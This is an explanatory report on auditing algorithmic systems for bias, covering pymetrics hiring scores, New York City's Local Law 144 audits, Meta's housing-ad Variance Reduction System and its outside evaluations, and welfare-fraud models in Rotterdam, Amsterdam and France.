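About 60% of the applicants had no race on record. Some did not answer the question, and some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues think their figures understate the number of people affected, because they could not count applicants of unknown race or assess positions with too little data. The gaps they measured could be too large or too small if people who state their race tend to score differently from people who don't. The study also applied an American rule to a worldwide pool. Only 16% of applicants were recorded as living in the United States, though more than half had no country on record. The most common city was London.

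The data did not include job performance, so the researchers could not tell whether recommended applicants did the job better, or whether another test would have served the employer as well with smaller gaps between groups. Under US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not by itself make a hiring test illegal. The researchers also did not know whom the employers hired. Some clients saw two levels of recommendation and some saw five, and managers may have treated the middle levels differently.

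*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, goes further than the paper. It states that the tools "increase racial bias", but the study did not measure what the same employers would have done without them. A recruiter reading CVs might have produced smaller or larger gaps. The summary also describes 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to the affected positions, but it is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to those positions.

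Outsiders can no longer check the study against the original data. pymetrics provided the data under an agreement that ended on December 31, 2025 and required the university to delete its copy within 24 hours of that date. The company had 30 days to review any draft and could remove only its confidential information, so it could not veto the findings, but it did choose whether to share any data. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing theirs, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

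### Local Law 144

New York City has a weaker requirement, which applies to employers. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires an employer that relies on automated hiring or promotion tools to commission a yearly bias audit, post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The summary is selective disclosure, although the law specifies some of what it must include.

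The summary gives a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. This may reveal little about an employer that interviews only the top tenth. The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. It doesn't have to cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

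The city's rules allow an auditor to combine data from different kinds of job and from many employers that use the same tool. Bommasani and colleagues note that the official example of the calculation also appears to combine all the data. A summary based on all of pymetrics' applications would have reported an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and would not have shown the 82 positions. The researchers recommend that auditors and regulators measure each position separately.

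*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes what employers had published. The city keeps no central list, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours searching, and by early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

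The small number does not prove that employers are breaking the law, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human decision. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the rules cover them. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that called the result "null compliance", meaning that when an employer posts nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has ignored the law or falls outside it.

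The published audits were difficult to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of them. They thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all posted results from the same underlying analyses of tools made by HireVue, another hiring-software company. The rules permit this, but a reader of one employer's page usually could not tell how many of the applicants, if any, had applied to that employer. The rules also let auditors use invented test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used such data. One report generated its applicants' scores with a random-number function, so it provides no evidence of how the tool treats people.

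About half of the audits (53%) reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Missing data made the other results uncertain as well, since 83% of the audits lacked race or sex for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move each ratio. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected b, and x more people are of unknown race, then the group's true selection rate must lie between

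b/(a + x) and (b + x)/(a + x)

Suppose the tool selected 100 of a group's 200 known applicants, the most successful group had a selection rate of 55%, and the auditor did not know the race of 50 other applicants. The published impact ratio would be 0.91, but the true ratio could be anything from 0.73 to 1.09. The lower figure assumes that all 50 belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all, and the upper figure assumes that it selected them all.

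By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. This extreme case is unlikely because it requires all the unknown applicants to come from one group. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants were split between groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The selection rate among the unknown applicants could still vary, so this second calculation also gives a range of possible results rather than an estimate of how many tools fail.

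Employers had little reason to fear the city if they published a poor summary or none. Gerchick and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no enforcement action under the law. That December, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in 32 companies' published audits, where the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had found one.

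The department relied mostly on complaints, and many never reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's public services line, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. Job applicants are also poorly placed to complain, because an impact ratio describes hundreds of people and nobody can infer it from one rejection. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include better complaint handling and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

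Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. More inspections could lead employers to publish more summaries, with fewer errors, but under the existing rules inspectors would still have to accept a summary that combines every job into one figure.

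## Meta's housing ads: outside experiments and court-supervised reports

In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta accepted stricter terms for its housing ads than New York City imposes on hiring tools. It had to measure each ad's audience separately, meet numerical targets and send its figures to an outside reviewer every four months. The reviewer reported that Meta met the targets. Researchers who bought ads on Meta's platform confirmed that audiences had become more balanced, but also found that the ads reached fewer people and cost more per person.

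### Targeting and delivery

An advertiser on Facebook targets an ad by choosing who is eligible to see it, such as every adult in one city. Few budgets cover everyone who is eligible, so Meta's algorithm picks the people who actually see the ad, a step called delivery.

Early complaints were about targeting. In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers stop African Americans from seeing their ads. Facebook restricted the targeting options for housing in a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance. Meta's vice president of civil rights, Austin (2023), explained in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that advertisers of housing, jobs or credit in the US, Canada and some European countries can no longer target by age, gender or postcode.

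Even so, an evenly targeted ad can reach an uneven audience. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests or activity could affect how ads reach different groups, even without those targeting options. The reason lies in how the platform fills each space on a user's screen. It holds an auction among the ads that target the user, and Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

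total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. The quality score is a rating of the ad's pictures and text. Advertisers usually give Meta a budget and let it set the bid too.

Suppose an ad for a flat has a bid of $10 and a quality score of 0.05. Meta predicts a 2% chance that a certain man will click and a 1% chance that a certain woman will. The ad is worth 0.25 in the man's auction and 0.15 in the woman's. If the best rival ad is worth 0.20 in both, only the man sees the flat, although the advertiser targeted them equally. When predictions differ on average between men and women, the ad's audience becomes skewed.

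### Pairs of ads

A skewed audience does not prove that the algorithm caused the skew. More white people than Black people may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have bid more for one group. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) were the first to control for this, by running ads in pairs. Both ads had the same target audience and ran at the same time on the same budget, so who was online and what rivals bid affected them equally. Any difference between their audiences had to come from how the algorithm treated their content. In these experiments, Meta skewed delivery by race and gender even when the target audience was balanced.

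Unlike pairs of invented job applicants, the two inputs here differ in what they advertise, and the tester compares the people who see them.

Meta tells advertisers how many men and women saw an ad but not their race, so researchers infer race from the number of viewers Meta reports in each media market, a region such as Charlotte or Raleigh-Durham. They use voter records that list each person's race to select white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, then upload the combined list for Meta to match with its users. They count viewers in the first set of regions as white and viewers in the second as Black. Researchers can't separate the effect of race from that of region with a single ad, so they run a second ad to the same list for comparison, since regional differences should affect both.

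Differences in qualifications could also explain a skew in ad delivery, since an ad for a job that requires a particular skill might legitimately reach more of the people who have it. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) therefore paired ads for jobs that required the same qualifications, at employers whose staff differed in gender balance. They found a gender skew in Meta's delivery that qualifications could not explain, which made the skew potentially unlawful.

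In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, the same three researchers (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) adapted the idea to colleges by pairing for-profit colleges with public ones. Black students made up 25% of students at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public colleges. Some for-profit colleges also have a record of poor financial outcomes for graduates. One pair matched Strayer University, where 79% of students were Black, with Colorado State University, where 7% were. All six colleges offered online degrees, and most admitted the majority of applicants, so the two ads in each pair should have looked like similar opportunities.

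When the ads used neutral pictures and wording, Meta showed the for-profit college's ad to relatively more Black users than the public college's ad. The difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs. The difference grew when the researchers used ads like the colleges' own, probably because the algorithm responded to the pictures as well as to the college. Meta also showed ads for three other colleges, whose marketing or enrolment practices had drawn legal scrutiny, to relatively more Black users than ads for public colleges.

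The researchers could not see the scores that Meta's algorithm gave each user, so they could not tell what caused the racial difference in ad delivery. Black users may have interacted more with for-profit colleges in the past, the colleges may have targeted similar people, or some users may have known the brand. Disparate impact is a legal doctrine based on outcomes, so a claim does not have to identify the cause at the start. A significant difference shifts the burden to the platform to explain and justify it.

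Test ads have also contributed to a legal case in Europe. The campaign group Global Witness ran real job ads on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording, and found that Facebook showed them selectively by gender. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later found that Meta's delivery of job ads discriminated by sex, according to a campaign lawyer interviewed in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026).

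### The settlement and its measure of balance

The Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. It was the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* The complaint covered targeting by protected traits, a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and the ad delivery algorithm.

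Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case. It also gave up the audience-matching tool for housing ads and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the people who see an ad more closely resemble the people eligible to see it. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that the two sides had agreed on targets and that the court would oversee Meta's compliance until June 27, 2026.

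The system starts once enough people have seen an ad. It compares the audience so far with the eligible audience, applies a multiplier to the ad's bids to reduce the difference, and repeats this as the campaign runs. A machine-learning model chooses whether to raise or lower the bid for each user. Meta gives the model only a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the ad's audience, not the user's race or gender.

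In the invented auction above, multiplying the bid by 1.6 for the woman raises the ad's value to 0.21, so she sees the ad too. Multiplying the bid by 0.7 for the man instead lowers the value to 0.19, so he no longer sees it. Either change treats the two users alike, but with the second, neither sees the ad.

The settlement measures balance in impressions. An impression is one showing of an ad, so a person who sees an ad five times accounts for five. For each group, the delivery ratio is its share of the ad's impressions. The eligible ratio is its share of the impressions that the whole eligible audience received in the previous 30 days. A group that spends more time on Facebook therefore has a higher eligible ratio. The ad's variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios:

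variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Variance here means roughly the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the baseline, not the usual statistical measure of spread. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, and 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%.

Accounts differ on which ad impressions the baseline includes. According to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report by the settlement's reviewer, it includes only impressions of housing ads in the previous 30 days, while according to Imana, Shen and colleagues, it includes impressions of all ads. The difference could matter because a baseline drawn from housing ads alone would carry forward any skew in past housing ads.

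Meta calculates variance separately for gender, which users state in their profiles, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes. It uses four racial groups: white, Black, Hispanic and other. Suppose their eligible ratios for an ad are 60%, 15%, 15% and 10%, and their delivery ratios are 68%, 9%, 13% and 10%. The variance is ½ × (8 + 6 + 2 + 0), or 8%, but Black users receive 40% fewer impressions than their eligible ratio would give them, while white users receive 13% more. The impact ratio between these two groups is 0.53. A group with an eligible ratio of 10% could receive no impressions without pushing the variance above 10%.

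The settlement sets targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance is at or below 5% or 10%, but does not require every ad to stay below a set variance. The targets rose during 2023 and then stayed fixed. The table gives the targets and results for ads with at least 300 impressions, from Guidehouse's first report and its fifth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| | Target, early 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target since December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
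|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender variance at most 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Gender variance at most 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race variance at most 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race variance at most 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target in both periods. In the second period, about 16% of housing ads still had a racial variance above 10%, which the settlement allows. The two sets of results are not perfectly comparable, because the 2023 figures include only ads that started and finished within the period, while Meta planned to count ads from 2024 on by their end date alone.

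### Guidehouse's reports

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. For each housing ad, Meta gave it the dates, the impressions by group for the eligible and actual audiences, and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage from these totals, and its results matched Meta's to the tenth of a percentage point. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the accuracy of the totals Meta supplied.

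To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse invented users and ads, had Meta process them, and compared the output with its own calculations. These tests showed how sensitive the measure is to two of Meta's choices.

Meta adds random noise to its estimated racial totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. In the 2023 test, the noise made Meta's results look worse on average than they were, raising the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cutting the share of ads with a variance of 5% or less from 54.2% to 32.9%. It also made the figure for a single ad unreliable. Over 30 runs on the same data, one invented ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%.

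Meta also requires a probability of 50% before it assigns someone to a racial group. When Guidehouse tried 60% in its own noise-free calculations in 2023, the share of invented ads at or below 10% variance fell from 96.0% to 59.5%. In 2024, with a much larger set of invented data, the same change moved coverage by at most about two percentage points. The effect evidently depends on the data, and neither test shows how large it is for real ads. Guidehouse accepted 50% because published research and industry practice support a threshold between 50% and 60%.

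Meta knew that the invented data came from its reviewer, Guidehouse, which could not check whether Meta processed this data the same way as real data. The emissions test that Volkswagen's cars passed had the same weakness.

The data that Guidehouse received did not include how many different people saw each ad or what the advertiser paid to reach them, which a regulator might want to know. Without comparable ads delivered by the old system, Guidehouse could not measure how much the new one had changed. It ran no test ads. The targets cover only housing ads, and only race and gender, although the Fair Housing Act also prohibits discrimination on other grounds, including religion, disability and family status. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system does not protect people who face discrimination because of a combination of traits.

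Coverage also counts ads instead of impressions, so an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Meta could therefore meet its targets while leaving the biggest campaigns unbalanced. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using about 33,000 political ads from Meta's public library as a stand-in for housing ads. The target for race lets 19% of ads exceed a variance of 10%. The largest 19% of the political ads accounted for 78.9% of impressions, compared with 19% for a random 19% of the ads.

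There is no evidence that Meta did this. Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence against it, since coverage for race at the 10% threshold was 85.5% for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and 83.8% for all ads with more than 300. But a campaign with 1,000 impressions is still small, so these figures reveal little about the largest campaigns. Guidehouse had the number of impressions for each ad and could have published coverage by size, as Imana and colleagues recommend.

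### One ad, with and without the system

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running each ad twice. They declared one copy as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and left the other undeclared. Meta prohibits undeclared housing ads, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected that, with the system off, the hair product ad would reach mostly Black women and the golf ad mostly white men.

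The target audiences came from North Carolina's voter records. Each list had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Every ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. Six ads, two traits and three repetitions gave 36 pairs.

Unlike in the earlier experiments, the two copies went to separate random lists so that they would not bid against each other for the same people. But rival advertisers might then have bid differently for the two lists, so the researchers repeated each comparison on three sets of lists.

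They also had to estimate the baseline, because only Meta knows how many ads each user saw in the previous month. They used the average audience of all the ads with the system on, which was 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% male and 55% female. This estimate makes the system look better, since ads tend to lie close to their own average. They would still have detected a system that did nothing, because the audiences for hair products and golf would have been far apart.

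For race, the variance was above 10% in all 18 undeclared ads and below 10% in all 18 declared ads, including 15 where it was below 5%. Gender variance had less room to fall, because it was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs. These results, which do not rely on Meta's own racial estimates, support Meta's claim that the system reduces variance.

Meta extended the system to US job and credit ads in October 2023, though it was not legally required to. The evidence is weaker for these ads. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55% to 60%, closer to the 60% to 65% for the undeclared copy. Variance stayed above 10%, the settlement's threshold for housing ads.

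That finding is based on one strongly skewed ad, repeated three times for each category, and depends on the housing baseline also applying to jobs and credit. Meta may have set looser thresholds for these categories, or the system may work less well on them. Meta has not published targets that would let outsiders distinguish between these explanations.

### Levelling down

The experiments also measured reach, the number of different people who see an ad. With the system on, reach fell by an average of 9.8%, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. Meta does not tell advertisers how the system changes their bids. A likely explanation is that it bids more to reach people who would otherwise have seen a competing ad, so a fixed budget runs out sooner.

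A more balanced audience can therefore be smaller. Suppose the eligible audience is half women and half men, but the ad reaches 6,000 women and 4,000 men, once each. The platform can remove this variance in several ways.

| | Women reached | Men reached | Total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original delivery | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Levelling down | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 0% |
| Redistribution | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0% |
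| Levelling up | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 0% |

Levelling down means making two groups equal by giving the better-served group less. In the table, 2,000 women lose the ad and no man gains it. The settlement's measure gives this result the same perfect score as the other two because it compares shares rather than totals.

Some of the real ads came close to this. In the hair-product tests, which the researchers examined group by group, both groups lost reach in four of six pairs. In a fifth pair, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number. The researchers later corrected an error in their figures for men, but their conclusions did not change.

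Counting impressions also hides how often each person sees an ad. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Half of the impressions go to each sex, so if the eligible audience is also half men and half women, the variance is zero.

Meta could fix both problems by measuring reach and requiring that the total not fall. The researchers also tested a simpler way to balance an audience by splitting the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that had the system on. Across 36 comparisons, the split campaigns generally reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

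The lower reach therefore results from Meta's design, at least for small campaigns. Nobody has tested whether splitting the budget would work as well for large ones, and equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences. Most advertisers could not split the budget themselves because they do not know the race of the people they target, but Meta could do it for them using the race estimates it already makes.

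Austin presents the system as an advance in a field without settled standards, writing that Meta "cannot wait for consensus to make progress". He explains how the system measures audiences and protects privacy. He also reports that the reviewer verified Meta's compliance, but does not mention reach or the cost to advertisers.

### After court oversight

The court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. As of November 2025, the docket showed no request to extend it. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since oversight ended, or at the same thresholds. At that point, Austin's page, where the reviewer's reports were to be posted on an ongoing basis, had not been updated since December 2023.

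The Justice Department's case page lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024, with a revision that December. At one report every four months, three more would have been due by the end of 2025, but the department last updated the page in January 2025, so later reports may exist.

Meta still requires advertisers to declare certain ads. In January 2025 it replaced the credit category with a wider one for financial products and services, according to Meta's *2025 Out-of-cycle changes* (2025). Its help page on the declared categories hardly changed between June 28 and August 1, 2026, as recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such pages. But declaring an ad also restricts its targeting, so the continued requirement does not show that the system still adjusts delivery.

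Outsiders could check whether Meta has switched off or weakened the system by running the declared and undeclared ads again. If the two copies of a golf ad now reached equally skewed audiences, Meta would probably have done one or the other. The 36 pairs in the 2025 evaluation cost $1,440 in advertising and required no permission from Meta beyond an ordinary advertiser's account.

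## Rotterdam and Amsterdam: welfare-fraud models opened to outsiders

Researchers had to infer from outputs how COMPAS weighs age and how Meta's system delivers ads. The Dutch city of Rotterdam, however, gave reporters the model it had used to score welfare recipients for fraud risk, so they could enter any person's details and get the score. Amsterdam gave reporters access to a similar model that it was still developing, and France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has published the formula it now uses.

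### What Rotterdam handed over

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients, who must by law report changes in their finances or living situation. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked them with a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some had to supply bank statements, and others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. The city told Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, that it wanted to find changes before people had received too much or too little money for too long.

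Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to hand over a working model. The city first sent the code that trained the model, a list of variables with their relative importance, its own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. After months of negotiation, it also sent the trained model file. Without it, the reporters would have known how the city trained its model but could not have reproduced anyone's score.

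The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead, it sent a web page of charts showing the distribution of each variable. When the reporters opened the page's source code, they found that the city had accidentally included the individual records behind the charts. Percentages in the 2023 methodology imply that the records covered about 12,700 people. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, and they lacked the column that showed whether investigators had found a violation.

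The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine tests to a person's data, such as whether the person was female, and assigned a number based on the results. Each later tree corrected some of the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model converted the sum of the trees' numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Nobody could work out the effect of one variable by reading 500 trees, so the reporters ran the model.

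### Changing one characteristic at a time

The reporters compared scores in two ways, counting the top 10% as high risk, as the city had. They first compared the scores of groups as they occurred in the training data, such as men and women. They then made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. This paired test on thousands of real profiles isolated the effect of gender.

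| | Groups as they occur in the data | Same people, one characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' share of high scores, relative to their share of the data | 1.7 | 1.09 (one child) |
| Chance of a high score without having passed the Dutch language requirement, relative to having passed | almost 2 | more than 1.5 |
| Women's average score, relative to men's | 0.01 higher | almost 0.02 higher |

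Parenthood itself therefore explains little of why so many parents scored high. Most of the effect came from other things that parents tended to have in common, such as having been in a relationship. Being female, by contrast, did raise the score, but other differences between men and women hid part of the effect. In the second test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high score.

Language had a larger effect. About 20 variables concerned it, and when the reporters changed those that measured Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to get a high score as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language indirect discrimination by origin. Age had the largest effect and could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

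Some characteristics can't change independently. For example, a person with no children cannot be a parent. The reporters found more than 130 such rules in the code and the data and changed the linked variables together. Some of the altered profiles were still unlikely, such as a person over 60 with a young child.

The reporters also changed several characteristics at once. When they gave everyone in the data the profile of a migrant mother with money problems and poor Dutch, more than 26% scored high, over five times as many as with the opposite profile. They had built the migrant-mother profile from characteristics they already knew raised the score. The result shows how strongly disadvantages could combine, but not how many people in Rotterdam had all of them.

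Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified such biases before using the model by examining its categories and the history of Dutch welfare. The list of variables would have raised suspicion, but it would not have shown how large each effect was, or that being single made little difference to the score while the length of a person's last relationship mattered.

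### The training labels

The model learned from people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The fraud label included honest mistakes. About half of the people in the training data were labelled "fraud", compared with about 21% of recipients the city had investigated at random.

The city had picked many of the others because of anonymous tips, or in campaigns aimed at one group, such as young men in a particular neighbourhood. Such choices can create a false pattern. Suppose tips uncover more violations than campaigns do, and most of the women in the data were picked because of tips. The model would then associate being a woman with fraud, even if women and men broke the rules equally often. Without the labels, the reporters could not check whether this had happened.

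The data also included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have contained about 880. The model therefore learned to score young people harshly from very few examples.

The missing labels also prevented the reporters from calculating error rates. They had the Rotterdam model but not the outcomes, whereas ProPublica had the outcomes for COMPAS but not the formula. The reporters could show that people with poor Dutch scored higher, but not whether the model wrongly flagged them more often.

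The reporters did have the city's own evaluation, which found the model 50% better than random selection. If random checks find a violation in 21% of cases, the model would find one in about 32%, so roughly two thirds of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance graph for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but the advantage over chance was small for a system that selected people for intrusive investigations.

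The code contained a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a certain age, gender, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had not run this check, though someone reading only the code might have assumed that it had. The city also said that similar internal assessments had later found bias that it could not remove. It paused the model in 2021. By then, external auditors had warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them, according to an article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

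Rotterdam accepted the reporters' overall findings. The results apply to the version used in 2020 and 2021, because the city retrained the model every year. About 70% of the variables were the same as in the first version.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam wanted to avoid these problems. Its caseworkers screened welfare applications and sent doubtful ones to an investigator. The city built a model called Smart Check to take over the screening. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city consulted academics and a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

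The model used 15 variables, none of which stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background. The city chose an Explainable Boosting Machine, which lets people see how much each variable adds to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw asked for details of the system in early 2023. The city disclosed the system's code, documentation and several versions of the model, as the Pulitzer Center recounts. Data-protection law stopped the city from sharing real applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself. It gave them counts of correct and incorrect flags for eight demographic comparisons, in three sets of data, before and after it corrected the model. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that the city had altered the numbers but could not rule it out. The city also failed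 to reproduce some of its earlier results exactly.

The counts allowed the reporters to measure the original model's bias in several ways.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
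| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the groups' underlying rates differ. The table implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled as needing investigation. Those labels came from caseworkers, whose judgements the city admitted were subjective.

Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row, the false positive share, to spread needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off than Dutch ones. By the measure in the third row, which ProPublica had used for COMPAS, they were 70% worse off. The gaps differ because the false positive share includes people who did need investigating in its denominator, and they made up more of the non-Dutch group.

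### The correction and the pilot

Before using the model on live applications, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men and, apparently, Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

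The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, changing how much each example counted. Among applications that needed investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the rest. It did the opposite among applications that did not need investigation. This weakened the link the model could learn between a need for investigation and any variable associated with nationality.

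The city corrected only for nationality when it retrained the model. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal, but other gaps grew. The share of flags that were wrong differed more between groups than before. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong had already been more likely to be flagged than other applicants, and that gap widened too.

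The City of Amsterdam listed equal treatment as an advantage of the new approach in the national register of algorithms and cited its bias analysis. From June to August 2023 it ran a pilot in which the model screened every incoming application. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. The city shelved the project that November.

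### Why the complete file did not predict the pilot

Someone with the model file can compute the score of any application they enter, but cannot tell from the file who will apply, how many applications will need investigation or how investigators will judge the ones the model flags.

More than half of the training examples were labelled as needing investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of real cases. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the 0.56 threshold was too low for the pilot. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags.

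Such a change can also upset the balance between groups, even if the model stays the same. A group's false positive share is the share of its applications that are sound multiplied by the rate at which the model flags sound applications. Suppose 40% of group A's applications in the test data are sound and the model flags 35% of those, while 50% of group B's are sound and the model flags 28% of those. Both groups have a false positive share of 14%. If 90% of each group's applications are sound once the system goes live, and the model flags sound ones at the same rates as before, the shares rise to 31.5% for A and 25.2% for B.

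This mechanism doesn't explain what happened in Amsterdam. Like group A, non-Dutch applicants had fewer sound applications in the earlier data, so the change in the example would have moved the burden back onto them. In the pilot, the burden moved onto Dutch applicants instead. Perhaps different kinds of people applied, or investigators judged the live cases differently. Chance may also have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months. Lighthouse Reports did not find a clear cause, and the totals the city supplied are not detailed enough to identify one.

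The pilot also removed the best comparison, because the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening and nobody could measure how caseworkers would have treated the same applicants.

### France's published formula

CNAF's system is much larger, scoring all 13.8 million households that receive benefits. The agency describes its model as a way to find errors rather than fraud. The model predicts whether a household has been overpaid by at least €600 in total over at least six months. In its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), CNAF explains that benefits depend on what people declare, the rules are complicated and it has limited staff. It targets overpayments because about 60% of them remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. In 2024 the previous model led to 166,000 checks, 7% of which ended in a finding of fraud. These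 checks made up less than 1% of all checks but nearly half of those done in person.

Outsiders first saw versions that CNAF no longer used. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, obtained the old code and published it with its variables and weights in *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries*. The weights ranged from −0.81 to +0.89, according to a parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale, and the program added them up and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. CNAF withheld the version then in use, which dated from 2018.

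On January 15, 2026, CNAF published the four programs that calculate the score in its new model, which it had begun using that month. Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), it was still defending the secrecy of its current code before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations want the court to end the scoring. At the end of January, they were still waiting for the 2018 version.

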